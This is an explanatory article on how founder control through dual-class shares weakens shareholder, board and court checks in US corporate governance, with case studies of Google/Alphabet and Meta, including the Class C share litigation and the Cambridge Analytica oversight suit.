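# Founder control, dual-class shares and the limits of corporate governance checks

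## How shareholders, boards and courts are meant to check a company's leadership

Corporate governance is the set of rules and customs that determine who runs a company, who chooses those people and who can stop them. In the United States, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and courts hear complaints that directors or executives have failed in their duties. Founder control disrupts this system because a founder with enough votes chooses the board that is supposed to supervise the founder, and the other shareholders cannot change the result even if they all object.

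Founders usually keep control through dual-class shares, where one class carries more votes per share than another. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that about 10% of companies joining the US stock market in 2000 had unequal votes, against about 35% in 2025. The largest such company is SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, holds about 42% of its equity and more than 80% of the votes. Google and Meta, which both build advanced AI systems, also have founders with extra votes, while OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual arrangements for choosing their boards.

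### Who decides what

Company law in the United States is mostly state law, and most large listed companies are incorporated in Delaware, wherever their offices are. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the business of every company under the direction of its board. Shareholders have no right to manage the business, according to Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, which disputes the common belief that they own and run it. They cannot, for example, order a company to build or abandon a product.

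Shareholders can check a company's leadership by choosing its directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, a company holds a yearly meeting to elect directors, and if 13 months pass without one, any shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, to order it. Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove directors between elections without giving a reason. The main exception is a staggered board, whose directors stand for election in two or three groups in different years. Shareholders can normally remove those directors only for misconduct or similar cause, so opponents of a board with three groups usually need two annual meetings to win a majority of its seats.

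The board in turn hires and fires the executives, but it cannot remove one of its own members. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites a 2010 ruling, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, in which the Court of Chancery repeated that only shareholders can do that. A chief executive who is also a director may therefore remain on the board after being fired as chief executive.

### The four ordinary checks

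Shareholders who dislike how a company is led can vote against the directors, sell their shares or sue. The board can dismiss the chief executive. Each of these checks works only under certain conditions, which are met less often than one would expect from the formal rules.

For votes to check a board, shareholders need an alternative to vote for and a reason to inform themselves. Under Delaware's default plurality rule, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed director can win with a single vote. Most large companies have adopted some form of majority rule instead, according to Open Casebook. Giving shareholders a reason to inform themselves is harder. Index funds, which buy every share in a market index, own much the same companies as their competitors and compete largely on cost. A fund that studies a board's record pays the full cost, while rival funds holding the same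 shares get the same gain.

A shareholder who is unhappy with the leadership can sell, but selling disciplines the leadership only indirectly. If enough holders sell, the price falls, and the company raises less money from any new shares it issues. A low price also attracts bidders, who can buy a majority of the votes, replace the board and run the company differently. This threat is real only if those votes are for sale. A company that does not need new capital, and whose founder will not sell the controlling shares, can withstand a low price for years.

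When directors overpay for an acquisition, the company is the injured party, but the board ordinarily decides whether the company sues, so the directors would have to sue themselves. Courts therefore allow a shareholder to bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. For example, a pension fund that owns shares can sue the directors who approved the purchase, and any damages go to the company. The fund must usually first ask the board to act, or show that too many directors are compromised for the request to be worth making. It also needs evidence of what happened in the boardroom and a judge willing to question the board's decision.

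Dismissal by the board is the fastest of the four checks, since a majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive in one meeting. It requires directors who know what the chief executive is doing and do not depend on that person for their seats, income or standing. A board without that independence is called a captive board. Directors also need to keep their seats afterward, because whoever holds most of the votes can replace them with others who will reverse the decision.

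### The arithmetic of unequal votes

Delaware law gives each share one vote by default, but a company's charter, its founding legal document, can set a different rule. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld one such charter in 1977, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide Basics to Yearly Stock Holder Meetings*. That charter gave holders one vote for each of their first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares above 50. It reduced the voting power of large shareholders, whereas founders now use the same freedom to increase their own.

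How little a founder needs to own follows from a short calculation. Suppose the founder owns a fraction *s* of all the shares, each carrying *k* votes, and everyone else owns the remaining 1 − *s* with one vote each. The founder's votes are then in proportion to *ks* and everyone else's to 1 − *s*. The founder has a majority when

*ks* > 1 − *s*, that is, when *s* > 1/(*k* + 1).

A founder whose shares carry one vote each needs more than half the company's shares to hold a majority of the votes. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one, the threshold falls to 1/11, or 9.1%. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) gives the example of a company with 1,000 shares, in which a founder with 91 ten-vote shares casts 910 votes and the public, with the other 909 shares, casts 909. Lyft and Pinterest listed with twenty-vote shares, which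 lower the threshold to 4.8%. US exchanges set no upper limit on the number of votes per share.

The formula applies when the founder holds all the high-vote shares. If colleagues and early investors hold some too, the founder needs a larger stake. The formula gives the stake that guarantees a majority, but a smaller one is often enough because many shareholders do not vote. Even with ordinary shares, about 30% can give effective control, according to an episode of the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance.

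A growing company usually issues new shares to raise money or pay staff, and how much control the founder keeps depends on the votes those shares carry. For example, a founder with 200 ten-vote shares has 2,000 votes and can outvote public shareholders who hold 800 one-vote shares.

| Shares the company issues | Total shares | Founder's economic stake | Founder's voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20.0% | 71.4% |
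| 1,000 with one vote | 2,000 | 10.0% | 52.6% |
| 2,000 with one vote | 3,000 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 2,000 with no vote | 3,000 | 6.7% | 71.4% |
| 19,000 with no vote | 20,000 | 1.0% | 71.4% |

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each, issuing one-vote shares to other investors gradually dilutes the founder's control, and the founder loses the voting majority once their stake falls to 9.1% of the equity. A company can issue any number of non-voting shares without diluting the founder's votes. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, sold the public only non-voting shares when it listed in 2017, and its two founders held 89% of the votes and about 36% of the equity after the listing. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that the two could eventually reduce their combined stake to 2.8% of the equity and still hold a majority of the votes.

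Founders who sell high-vote shares lose votes, though most charters soften the loss. In 92% of the dual-class companies that Bebchuk and Kastiel examined, a high-vote share could become an ordinary one when its owner sold it. In their example, a founder holds 40 of a company's 100 shares and sells half of them. The founder's shares carry ten votes each, and the other 60 carry one. The founder keeps 71.4% of the votes because the sold shares convert, compared with 43.5% if they had kept their ten votes. The same clause raises a founder's voting power whenever another early insider sells high-vote shares.

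A charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect a fixed number of directors, instead of more votes per share. Under the Delaware Code, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. The family that controls the New York Times Company elects 70% of its board with less than 11% of the equity.

Once a founder has a majority of the votes, three of the four checks weaken. Other shareholders lose every contested election, a bidder cannot buy control without the founder's consent, and directors who dismiss the founder can expect to lose their own seats. Bebchuk and Kastiel compare such a founder with a hired manager and a majority owner. The hired manager of a company with scattered shareholders owns little of it, but the shareholders can remove that manager. They cannot remove a majority owner, who bears most of the cost of a bad decision. A founder with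 most of the votes but 5% of the equity is equally secure and bears only 5% of that cost. Adams and Ferreira judge the evidence inconclusive on whether companies of this kind do worse for their investors.

Stock-exchange rules give way at the same point. The New York Stock Exchange requires most directors of a listed company to be independent of it, but excuses a controlled company, one in which a single holder or group has more than half the voting power, as FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence* sets out. The founder in the table who owns 10% of the shares and 52.6% of the votes would qualify, and could fill most of the board with the company's own executives. (Federal rules still require an independent audit committee.)

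Some charters include a sunset clause, which ends special voting rights after a set time or event. For example, ten-vote shares might become one-vote shares seven years after listing. The trigger matters more than whether the charter has such a clause. Zynga, a maker of online games, gave its founder Mark Pincus shares with seventy votes each and promised to end the structure when the high-vote classes fell below 10% of total voting power. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that Pincus could reduce his stake to 0.15% of the company before that happened.

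### How courts review a decision

Shareholders can sue directors even when they cannot outvote them. How well a lawsuit works as a check depends on how closely a judge will examine what the directors did. Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, explains that courts find a breach of care only where directors were grossly negligent. A company's charter can also free directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but not the duty of loyalty.

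Courts start with the business judgment rule, a presumption under which they defer to a decision if directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. If a board studies a plan for a $10 billion data centre, approves it and loses all the money, a shareholder's lawsuit will almost certainly fail. The rule exists because investors want directors to take risks, and directors would take fewer if judges could second-guess them.

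Courts review a decision more strictly when it involves a conflict of interest. If a founder's company buys another business that the founder owns, a high price benefits the founder at the other shareholders' expense. Delaware courts have traditionally applied their strictest test, entire fairness, to such deals. The people who made the decision must prove that both the process and the price were fair, for instance by showing that someone independent negotiated the price and that comparable businesses sold for similar amounts.

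Two procedures help defendants avoid that test. The board can hand the deal to a special committee with authority to negotiate and to refuse. The committee has at least two directors, none of whom has a stake in the deal or a close tie to anyone who does. In the example, two outside directors would negotiate the price with the founder and could reject the deal. The company can also make the deal conditional on a vote of unaffiliated shareholders. If the founder holds 70 of 100 votes and the other shareholders cast 20 of theirs, the deal needs 11 of those 20 to pass.

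Since Delaware's legislature amended the law in 2025, either procedure, if properly followed, protects most deals with a controlling shareholder from a fiduciary suit. The state's Supreme Court upheld the change in February 2026, as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports. A buyout that takes a listed company private needs both procedures for this protection. A deal that has gone through neither can still stand if it was fair.

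All this law targets self-dealing. The duty of loyalty also requires directors to keep the company within the law and to make a good-faith effort to monitor whether executives comply. But if a founder commits the company to a project that is lawful and unselfish but dangerous, there is no conflict of interest for a court to examine, and the business judgment rule will normally protect the board that went along with it.

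### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a legal form that appears to fill this gap, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose. A board deciding whether to release a product early would have to weigh the revenue against the danger to users and bystanders.

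The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each of the three. Directors satisfy the requirement if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This protection is close to what the business judgment rule gives any other board. It lets directors put safety before profit without fear of investor lawsuits, but they are nearly as free to put profit before safety.

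Only shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation (PBC) balances competing interests, and only if they own enough shares. Ordinary derivative suits have no minimum holding, according to Open Casebook, but plaintiffs at a PBC must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At an unlisted PBC worth $500 billion, they would need $10 billion of shares, which only a handful of large investors could hold. If the same company were listed, $2 million of shares would be enough.

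Members of the public whom a public benefit corporation (PBC) is meant to benefit cannot sue its directors for breach of duty. Only someone who is owed a duty can sue for its breach, and under the Delaware Code directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, or of an interest the company's conduct affects. Someone injured by a PBC's product can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but cannot sue on the ground that the board gave safety too little weight. An investor may have standing to sue on that ground, but will seldom have a reason to if the neglect of safety raised the value of their shares.

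Even a shareholder who wins may get little. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the required interests properly has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. The usual charter clause against damages therefore applies, and the realistic remedy is a court order. Outsiders may also struggle to learn what the board did. A public benefit corporation (PBC) must report to shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it has to publish the report or use an outside standard only if its charter or bylaws require it.

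## Google: the argument for insulating founders, and the evidence

When Google listed in August 2004, dual-class shares were familiar at newspaper companies but unusual at technology companies. The public bought Class A shares with one vote each, while the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and other existing holders kept Class B shares with ten votes each. Page defended the choice in a letter to prospective investors that he called an "Owner's Manual", which the company still publishes as Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*.

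Page's main argument was that pressure to meet quarterly forecasts tempts companies to give up long-term opportunities. He wrote that he and Brin tried to plan around scenarios three to five years ahead. Google would back risky projects, such as one with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. A project like that is worth $100 million on average, so a company that funds many of them at $50 million each should come out well ahead, even though nine in ten fail. Shareholders who see a run of failures might vote to stop the funding before one succeeds. Page also wanted to make a hostile takeover harder, and he argued that a company organising the world's information had a responsibility to the public, which the founders' control would help it meet.

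Page wrote that new investors would have little ability to influence strategy through their votes, and that the promised benefits might never come. He also acknowledged that academic studies disagreed on whether dual-class shares depress a company's share price. After the listing, Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, the chief executive they had hired, held 37.6% of the votes.

Page expected the founders' control to grow as shares changed hands, because a Class B share becomes a one-vote Class A share when its owner sells it. Their control did grow, and *Protecting Public Shareholders* (Lee, 2015) reports that by 2013 he and Brin had 56.1% of the votes with about 15% of the equity.

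### The non-voting shares of 2012

Page and Brin's share of the votes was shrinking, however, because Google paid staff partly in new shares and the founders were gradually selling some of their own. Google could also issue more shares to buy companies. By Lee's share counts, issuing about 105 million more one-vote shares, equal to about 39% of those then outstanding, would have ended the founders' voting majority even if they had never sold another share.

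In April 2012, Page and Brin wrote in Google's *2011 Founders' Letter* that ordinary dilution would undermine their control over the very long term, though they conceded that there was no urgency. They proposed that Google create Class C shares, identical to the others except that they carried no vote, and give every shareholder one for each share already held. Someone with ten Class A shares would still have ten votes but would own twenty shares, each worth about half as much. Nobody's voting power would change immediately, but Google could later pay staff and buy companies with shares that added no votes.

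The plan would also have let the founders sell all their Class C shares, cutting their economic stake from 15% to about 7.5%, without losing any votes. To limit this, Page, Brin and Schmidt signed an agreement with a "stapling" clause. If one of them sold a Class C share, he also had to sell a Class B share or convert one into a Class A share. The clause lapses for the founders if their voting power falls below 34%.

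A special committee of independent directors considered the plan for 15 months and recommended it. Google did not make the plan conditional on a vote of unaffiliated shareholders, the other procedure companies use to defend deals that favour a controller. Such a vote would have failed. The proposal passed in June 2012 because the founders voted for it, although Lee reports that 85.3% of the Class A vote went against it.

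### What the lawsuit won

The Brockton Retirement Board, a Massachusetts pension fund, and another shareholder, Philip Skidmore, sued in Delaware. They brought a class action on behalf of the public shareholders instead of a derivative suit because they claimed that the loss fell on those shareholders, not the company. They called the plan "a thinly veiled attempt" to entrench the founders, as quoted in Compass Lexecon's *Google Inc. Class C Shareholder Litigation* (2013). Compass Lexecon was a consultancy working for the defence. Its president, Daniel Fischel, responded in an expert report that the economic evidence did not support the claim.

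The suit kept Google from issuing the shares for more than a year. The two sides settled in June 2013, just before trial, according to CBS News' *Google settlement means stock split can proceed*, so no judge decided whether the plan was fair.

Google kept its Class C shares and accepted three conditions. The board could waive the stapling clause only by a unanimous vote, on the recommendation of independent directors and with 30 days' public notice. If anyone sued over a waiver, the court would apply the entire fairness test. Independent directors would have to consider the effect on Class A holders before any acquisition that used more than ten million Class C shares. Google would compensate Class C holders if, over the first year, their shares traded on average more than 1% below Class A shares. It would pay a fifth of the difference for a gap of 1.5%, and the full 5% for a gap of 5% or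 more.

Leo Strine, then the head of the Court of Chancery, approved the settlement in October 2013. He said the founders were making "no economic sacrifice", the Associated Press reported in *Settlement approved in Google stock split lawsuit (Update)* (2013). But he also noted Google's extraordinary success and the risk that the plaintiffs would lose at trial. Lee thinks precedent constrained Strine. In *Williams v. Geier* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court had applied the business judgment rule to a change in voting rights that strengthened a controlling family, because the change applied to all shareholders on the same terms and shareholders with a majority of the votes had approved it.

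Google paid the compensation in May 2015 by issuing new Class C shares to all Class C holders, including Page and Brin. They received 0.0027455 of a share for each one they owned, according to a notice from OCC (2015), the clearing house for US stock options. On the settlement's scale, that corresponds to an average price gap of about 1.4%. Alphabet, Google's parent company since October 2015, recorded the cost as $522 million. The maximum would have been $7.5 billion, according to Associated Press' *Stock split could cost Google over $500 million* (2015).

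The 1.4% gap is weak evidence that the public lost very little. Two people already held a majority, so a Class A vote could not change any result, and its price is a poor measure of what control is worth to those who have it. Lee argues that the public lost the prospect of one day outvoting the founders, and that this loss could run into billions of dollars. The settlement did little to address this loss. At late-2014 prices, its ten-million-share condition applied only to acquisitions that used more than $5 billion of stock, and Google could stay under the limit by paying partly in cash. Facebook, now Meta, later proposed non-voting shares of its own but abandoned the plan.

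### Control without executive office

Page and Brin stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive and president in December 2019, but both are still directors and, formally, employees on a salary of $1 a year. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3% on 6 April 2026, for a combined 52.7%. Neither controls Alphabet alone, and if they voted on opposite sides, the other shareholders would decide the result.

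Page and Brin's economic stake is harder to establish because the proxy statement covers only voting shares, of which they own 11.2%. Brin also held about 360 million Class C shares in February 2026, almost exactly one for each of his Class B shares, according to FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026). That gives him about 5.9% of the company. If Page has kept the same ratio of Class C to Class B shares, he owns about 6.4%, and together they have a majority of the votes with roughly 12% of the equity.

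Page and Brin's voting majority now depends on Class C shares having no votes. Alphabet has awarded, or may still issue, about 1.02 billion of these shares under its staff plan, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a vendor of company-filing data. If each carried one vote and nothing else changed, Page and Brin's voting power would fall from 52.7% to 49.2%.

Raising money from investors barely affects the founders' control either. According to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), the company sold about $18 billion of new shares in June 2026, half of them Class C, partly to pay for AI infrastructure. The sale reduced Class B holders' combined voting power from 58.9% to 58.8%. A company worth more than $4 trillion can raise large sums by issuing relatively few shares, so its need for capital gives investors little say over who runs it.

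At the annual meeting that month, two investors asked Alphabet to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. The proposal received 31.1% of the votes cast. According to the analysis of the meeting, support outside Class B was about 96%, assuming every Class B share voted with the board. Alphabet's directors opposed the change, arguing that the existing structure shields the company from short-term pressure and lets it pursue large projects, including its work in AI.

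Investors also put forward four proposals on AI, covering water use, board oversight, misinformation and training data. By the same estimate, all four would have failed even if no Class B votes had been counted. The proposal on training data would have received the most support, about 38%, while a request to add AI oversight to the audit committee's duties would have received about 12%. Alphabet's other shareholders want the power to outvote the founders, but so far few have wanted to use it to tighten supervision of AI.

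### The theory of founder control

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, makes an argument close to Page's. Idiosyncratic vision is their term for a founder's belief that a particular plan will earn more than the market expects, when the founder cannot prove this to investors. The founder may be unable to explain the plan fully, or unwilling to reveal it to competitors. Halfway through, a good plan that needs more time can look like a bad one, so investors who can dismiss the founder may end the project too early, even if they are careful and honest.

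On this account, control is valuable to a founder because it allows the pursuit of a vision, not because it allows the founder to take money from other shareholders. If the plan succeeds, everyone gains in proportion to their shares. Goshen and Hamdani therefore distinguish the pursuit of a vision from self-dealing, such as selling the company an asset at an inflated price. They would let the controller make business decisions without interference and have courts police self-dealing strictly. But investors cannot tell a visionary from a founder who is wrong, and secure control protects both equally.

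Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, also law professors, accept for the sake of argument that dual-class shares can be worthwhile at listing. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), they question whether that stays true for decades. The founder who was the best person to run a young company may be a poor choice twenty years later, after the technology has changed. The founder may also lose interest, grow old or leave the shares to heirs. Founders also tend to sell shares to diversify their wealth, so they bear less and less of the cost of their mistakes.

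The last point can be put in numbers. Suppose a decision gives the founder a private benefit worth *b*, such as a favour to another business the founder owns, and reduces the value of the company by *L*. A founder with a fraction *s* of the equity bears *sL* of the loss, and so comes out ahead whenever

*b* > *sL*, that is, when *L* < *b*/*s*.

For a private benefit of $100 million, the largest loss that still leaves the founder better off is:

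| Founder's economic stake | Loss to the company | Part borne by other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 million | $100 million |
| 15% | $667 million | $567 million |
| 12% | $833 million | $733 million |
| 5% | $2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $9.9 billion |

The decline in the Google founders' stake from about 15% to 12% changed their incentives only modestly. The danger rises much faster when founders hold very small stakes, which non-voting shares make possible.

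A founder's shareholding can still be a strong restraint if the company is large enough. At June 2026 prices, a decision that reduced Alphabet's value by 1% would cost all its shareholders about $44 billion, including more than $5 billion for Page and Brin. Few private favours are worth so much. The restraint is weaker if a founder wants something money cannot buy, such as the power to decide how a new technology develops. Someone who already has more than $200 billion might well give up $5 billion for that.

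The same arithmetic explains why controllers seldom give up their extra votes voluntarily. Suppose equal voting would raise Alphabet's value by $20 billion. Page and Brin would gain about $2.4 billion but lose their control, so they would refuse if control was worth more than that to them. They would also refuse if they sincerely believed equal voting would harm the company. An outsider cannot tell which motive is behind a refusal, and the two theories assume different ones.

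### What the empirical studies found

Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick tested the incentive argument in *Extreme Governance* (2010). They compiled a comprehensive list of US dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002 and measured each company's value by Tobin's Q, which compares its market value with the value of its assets. In an ordinary company, insiders with more equity also have more votes, but dual-class shares separate the two, so their effects can be studied separately. They found that companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity, and less when insiders held more of the votes.

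That pattern fits the table, but it does not prove that control reduced value. Insiders at a company with poor prospects might sell their equity and keep their votes, in which case the low value would have come first. The three economists therefore ran a second analysis using features that predict dual-class status but should not affect later performance, such as whether the company was named after a person. The estimated effects were about the same size but statistically weaker, so chance is harder to rule out.

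In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared US dual-class companies, from their listing onward, with similar companies that had one vote per share. The dual-class companies were worth more on average at listing, but the premium disappeared within roughly six to nine years and then tended to become a discount. The result partly supports both theories, since founder control seems most valuable while a company is young and less so as it ages.

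All these comparisons are uncertain because companies are not assigned their share structures at random. Dhruv Aggarwal, Ofer Eldar, Yael Hochberg and Lubomir Litov showed in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2022) that founders obtain the most extra voting power when their bargaining position is strongest, for example because private investors are competing to fund them. Their companies are often the most promising. A high valuation at listing may therefore reflect the quality of the business, and its later decline may only be the usual fading of early enthusiasm. Matching companies by size, industry and growth cannot remove the problem entirely, because researchers cannot observe everything that strengthened the founder's bargaining position.

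A similar problem arises later in a company's life. Some dual-class companies move to equal votes, fail or are bought, so those that remain after ten years are not a fair sample of those that listed. Votes without equity seem to be a warning sign on average, but nobody can tell from these studies whether Google would have done better or worse with equal votes.

A lower share price also does not mean that every investor was cheated. People who bought Google shares in 2004 knew that the founders would have extra votes and could pay less for that reason. The founders' opponents had a stronger complaint in 2012, because the new shares changed the terms after investors had bought. Page replied that the founders had told investors in their 2004 letter to expect lasting founder control. Yet the 2004 charter had no non-voting shares, and investors could reasonably have expected to gain a majority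 of the votes eventually as Google issued new stock.

### When should founder control end?

Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a sunset clause that takes effect on a fixed date, such as ten or fifteen years after listing, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the controller vote to postpone it. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, recommends seven years. Cremers and his colleagues' findings offer some support for a date in that range, although an average across many companies is a weak guide to any one of them.

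In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon argued against ending dual-class structures on a fixed date, because nobody can know at listing when a founder will stop being useful, so any fixed term is arbitrary. A founder who sees the date approaching may also behave badly, for instance by selling the company early while control still commands a high price. They favour clauses triggered by an event, such as the founder's departure or a fall in the founder's stake.

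A seven-year sunset clause would have ended Google's ten-vote shares in August 2011, eight months before the founders proposed the Class C shares. Android, Page's example of patient investment, would have just fitted into that time. He recalled in the 2012 letter that Google took over three years to ship the first Android phone, and that the system took another three to reach critical mass. A project of the same length begun in 2008 would not have fitted. But losing guaranteed control need not have meant that Page and Brin lost their jobs. They would still have owned about 15% of a very successful company, and the other shareholders would have had little reason to remove them.

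A vote to extend the structure would probably have failed, since 85.3% of Class A votes were against the Class C plan. Google was thriving, so someone who agrees with Goshen and Hamdani could see that result as the mistake founder control prevents. But the investors may have been content with the founders' performance and wanted only to keep the ability to change their minds. Unlike a fixed end date, an extension vote gives a successful founder a chance to persuade them.

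Whether an event-based clause would have ended Page and Brin's control of Google depends on its wording. A clause that applied when the founders left executive office would have ended their control in December 2019, but one that applied when they stopped being employees would not have, because they were still employed on a $1 salary. A clause that applied when their stake fell below 10% of the equity would not have ended it either, if Page has kept his Class C shares. Anthropic also has a founder-departure clause, and its effect likewise depends on what counts as leaving.

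Investors need to obtain a sunset clause before the company lists, whatever event triggers it. Adding one later requires a charter amendment, which Page and Brin have enough votes to block. Aggarwal and his colleagues found that founders with stronger bargaining positions were less likely to accept a sunset clause.

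## Meta: a founder whom other shareholders cannot outvote

Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook in 2004 and is chairman and chief executive of its parent company, Meta. He can win an ordinary shareholder vote alone, whereas Page and Brin control Alphabet only when they vote together. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he held 341.8 million Class B shares, with ten votes each, on 1 April 2026. There were about 2.2 billion Class A shares, with one vote each. Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the votes and, on those share counts, about 13.5% of the equity.

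Diluting that majority would take a long time. Zuckerberg has about 3.4 billion votes and everyone else has 2.2 billion, so Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion more Class A shares before the others could outvote him. At the 2025 rate of about 62 million shares issued to staff, that would take nearly 20 years, and longer if Meta bought back some of its stock. Zuckerberg could also sell about 110 million shares, a third of his holding, and still have a majority. He would then own 9.1% of the equity, the minimum needed for a majority with ten-vote shares.

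If Class B shares ever carry less than half the votes, Meta's charter automatically gives it a staggered board, so opponents would normally need two annual meetings to win most of the seats.

### How Zuckerberg won control

Facebook created its two share classes in 2009, while it was still private, and gave existing holders the ten-vote Class B shares. When it applied to list in February 2012, Zuckerberg owned about 28% of the company but controlled about 57% of the votes, because several early investors had signed agreements letting him vote their shares. Most of those investors later sold, and each share they sold became a one-vote share. Zuckerberg now holds 99.8% of the remaining Class B shares and no longer needs those agreements to control a majority of the votes.

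In April 2012, a month before its listing, Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 employees and no revenue, for about $1 billion. Zuckerberg negotiated the price with Instagram's chief executive over a few days. The Wall Street Journal reported that the board learned of the deal only when it was nearly done. The directors still had to approve it, but Zuckerberg had the votes to replace them if they refused.

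Instagram became one of Meta's most valuable products, so the purchase illustrates what Goshen and Hamdani think founder control is for. A cautious board might have spent months questioning the price while a competitor bought the app. But Zuckerberg has the same freedom with Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and AI glasses and has never made an annual profit. It accounted for 18% of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. Other shareholders cannot stop that spending, just as they could not have stopped the Instagram deal, and they do not yet know whether it will pay off.

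### The non-voting shares of 2016

In April 2016 Facebook followed Google in proposing non-voting Class C shares. Every shareholder would have received two for each share they held. Zuckerberg had recently pledged to give away 99% of his Facebook shares during his lifetime, and the plan would have let him dispose of two-thirds of his economic stake without losing any votes. Applied to his present holding, it would let him cut his equity from 13.5% to 4.5% and keep 60.8% of the votes.

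A special committee of three outside directors negotiated the terms with Zuckerberg and obtained a sunset clause that would have ended his extra votes if he left the company's leadership. But according to filings in the lawsuit that followed, one of the three, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, texted Zuckerberg during the negotiation to advise him on how to win over the other two. The plan passed in June 2016 because of Zuckerberg's own votes.

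Shareholders brought a class action in Delaware. In September 2017, days before a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify, Facebook dropped the plan. He said the share price had risen enough for him to pay for his philanthropy and still keep control for 20 years or more.

These plaintiffs stopped the new shares from being issued, whereas the Google plaintiffs had settled for compensation and conditions on how the shares could be used. But the sunset clause was dropped along with the plan, so no provision now ends Zuckerberg's extra votes if he stops running Meta. The company also spent roughly $90 million on its own defence and the plaintiffs' lawyers. A pension fund sued the directors to recover that money. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the case in 2021 because the fund had not first asked the board to sue. The court held that the fund had not alleged enough to show that most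 directors were too dependent on Zuckerberg, or too exposed to liability themselves, to consider such a request fairly.

### The duty of oversight

Most shareholder suits challenge a board's decision, but directors can also be liable for failing to act while the company broke the law. Delaware lawyers call a suit over such a failure a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Court of Chancery ruling about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid heavy penalties over illegal payments to doctors.

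The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors breach the duty of oversight if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting violations to them, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 the court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because shareholders alleged that the board had no procedure for hearing about food safety.

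These claims rarely succeed because the shareholder must show bad faith. If a board receives a privacy report every quarter, misunderstands it and does too little, its directors have been careless, perhaps badly so. But they tried to do their job, and the usual charter clause protects them from damages for carelessness. To win, the shareholder needs evidence that directors knew they were failing in their duty, and any such evidence is in minutes and emails that the company holds.

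The duty of oversight also mainly concerns breaches of law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages. Citigroup had lost billions of dollars through bad business decisions, which judges do not review under this duty.

### Seven years to reach trial

The privacy suit against Meta's leaders avoided several of these difficulties. In 2012 Facebook had accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, about how it handled users' data, so the board knew exactly what the law required. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had secretly obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The FTC investigated whether Facebook had broken the order, and Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019.

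Shareholders brought a derivative suit in April 2018, accusing Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, of running an illegal data-harvesting business, and the directors of failing to stop them. They also claimed the board had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The defendants denied everything and blamed Cambridge Analytica's deceit.

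The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025) shows how much work the case took. Some of the shareholders first had to win a separate trial to get access to company records, and they eventually received 33,888 pages. In May 2023, five years after the first complaint, the court refused to dismiss the oversight claims. The plaintiffs then obtained 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses under oath, and four attempts at mediation failed.

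The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and ended the next morning, when the two sides agreed to settle before Zuckerberg, Sandberg and Andreessen had testified. It was the first trial of a Caremark claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

Meta received $190 million, about 2% of the $8 billion the shareholders had sought. Directors' and officers' liability insurance covered the payment, Tom Hals of Reuters reported, so neither Zuckerberg nor the other directors paid it themselves. The plaintiffs' lawyers planned to request up to 30% of the settlement plus $4.8 million in expenses, which would leave Meta with about $128 million. The board also agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers. The court approved the settlement in April 2026, while Meta was still considering moving its legal home out of Delaware,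 as Insurance Journal (2025) had reported.

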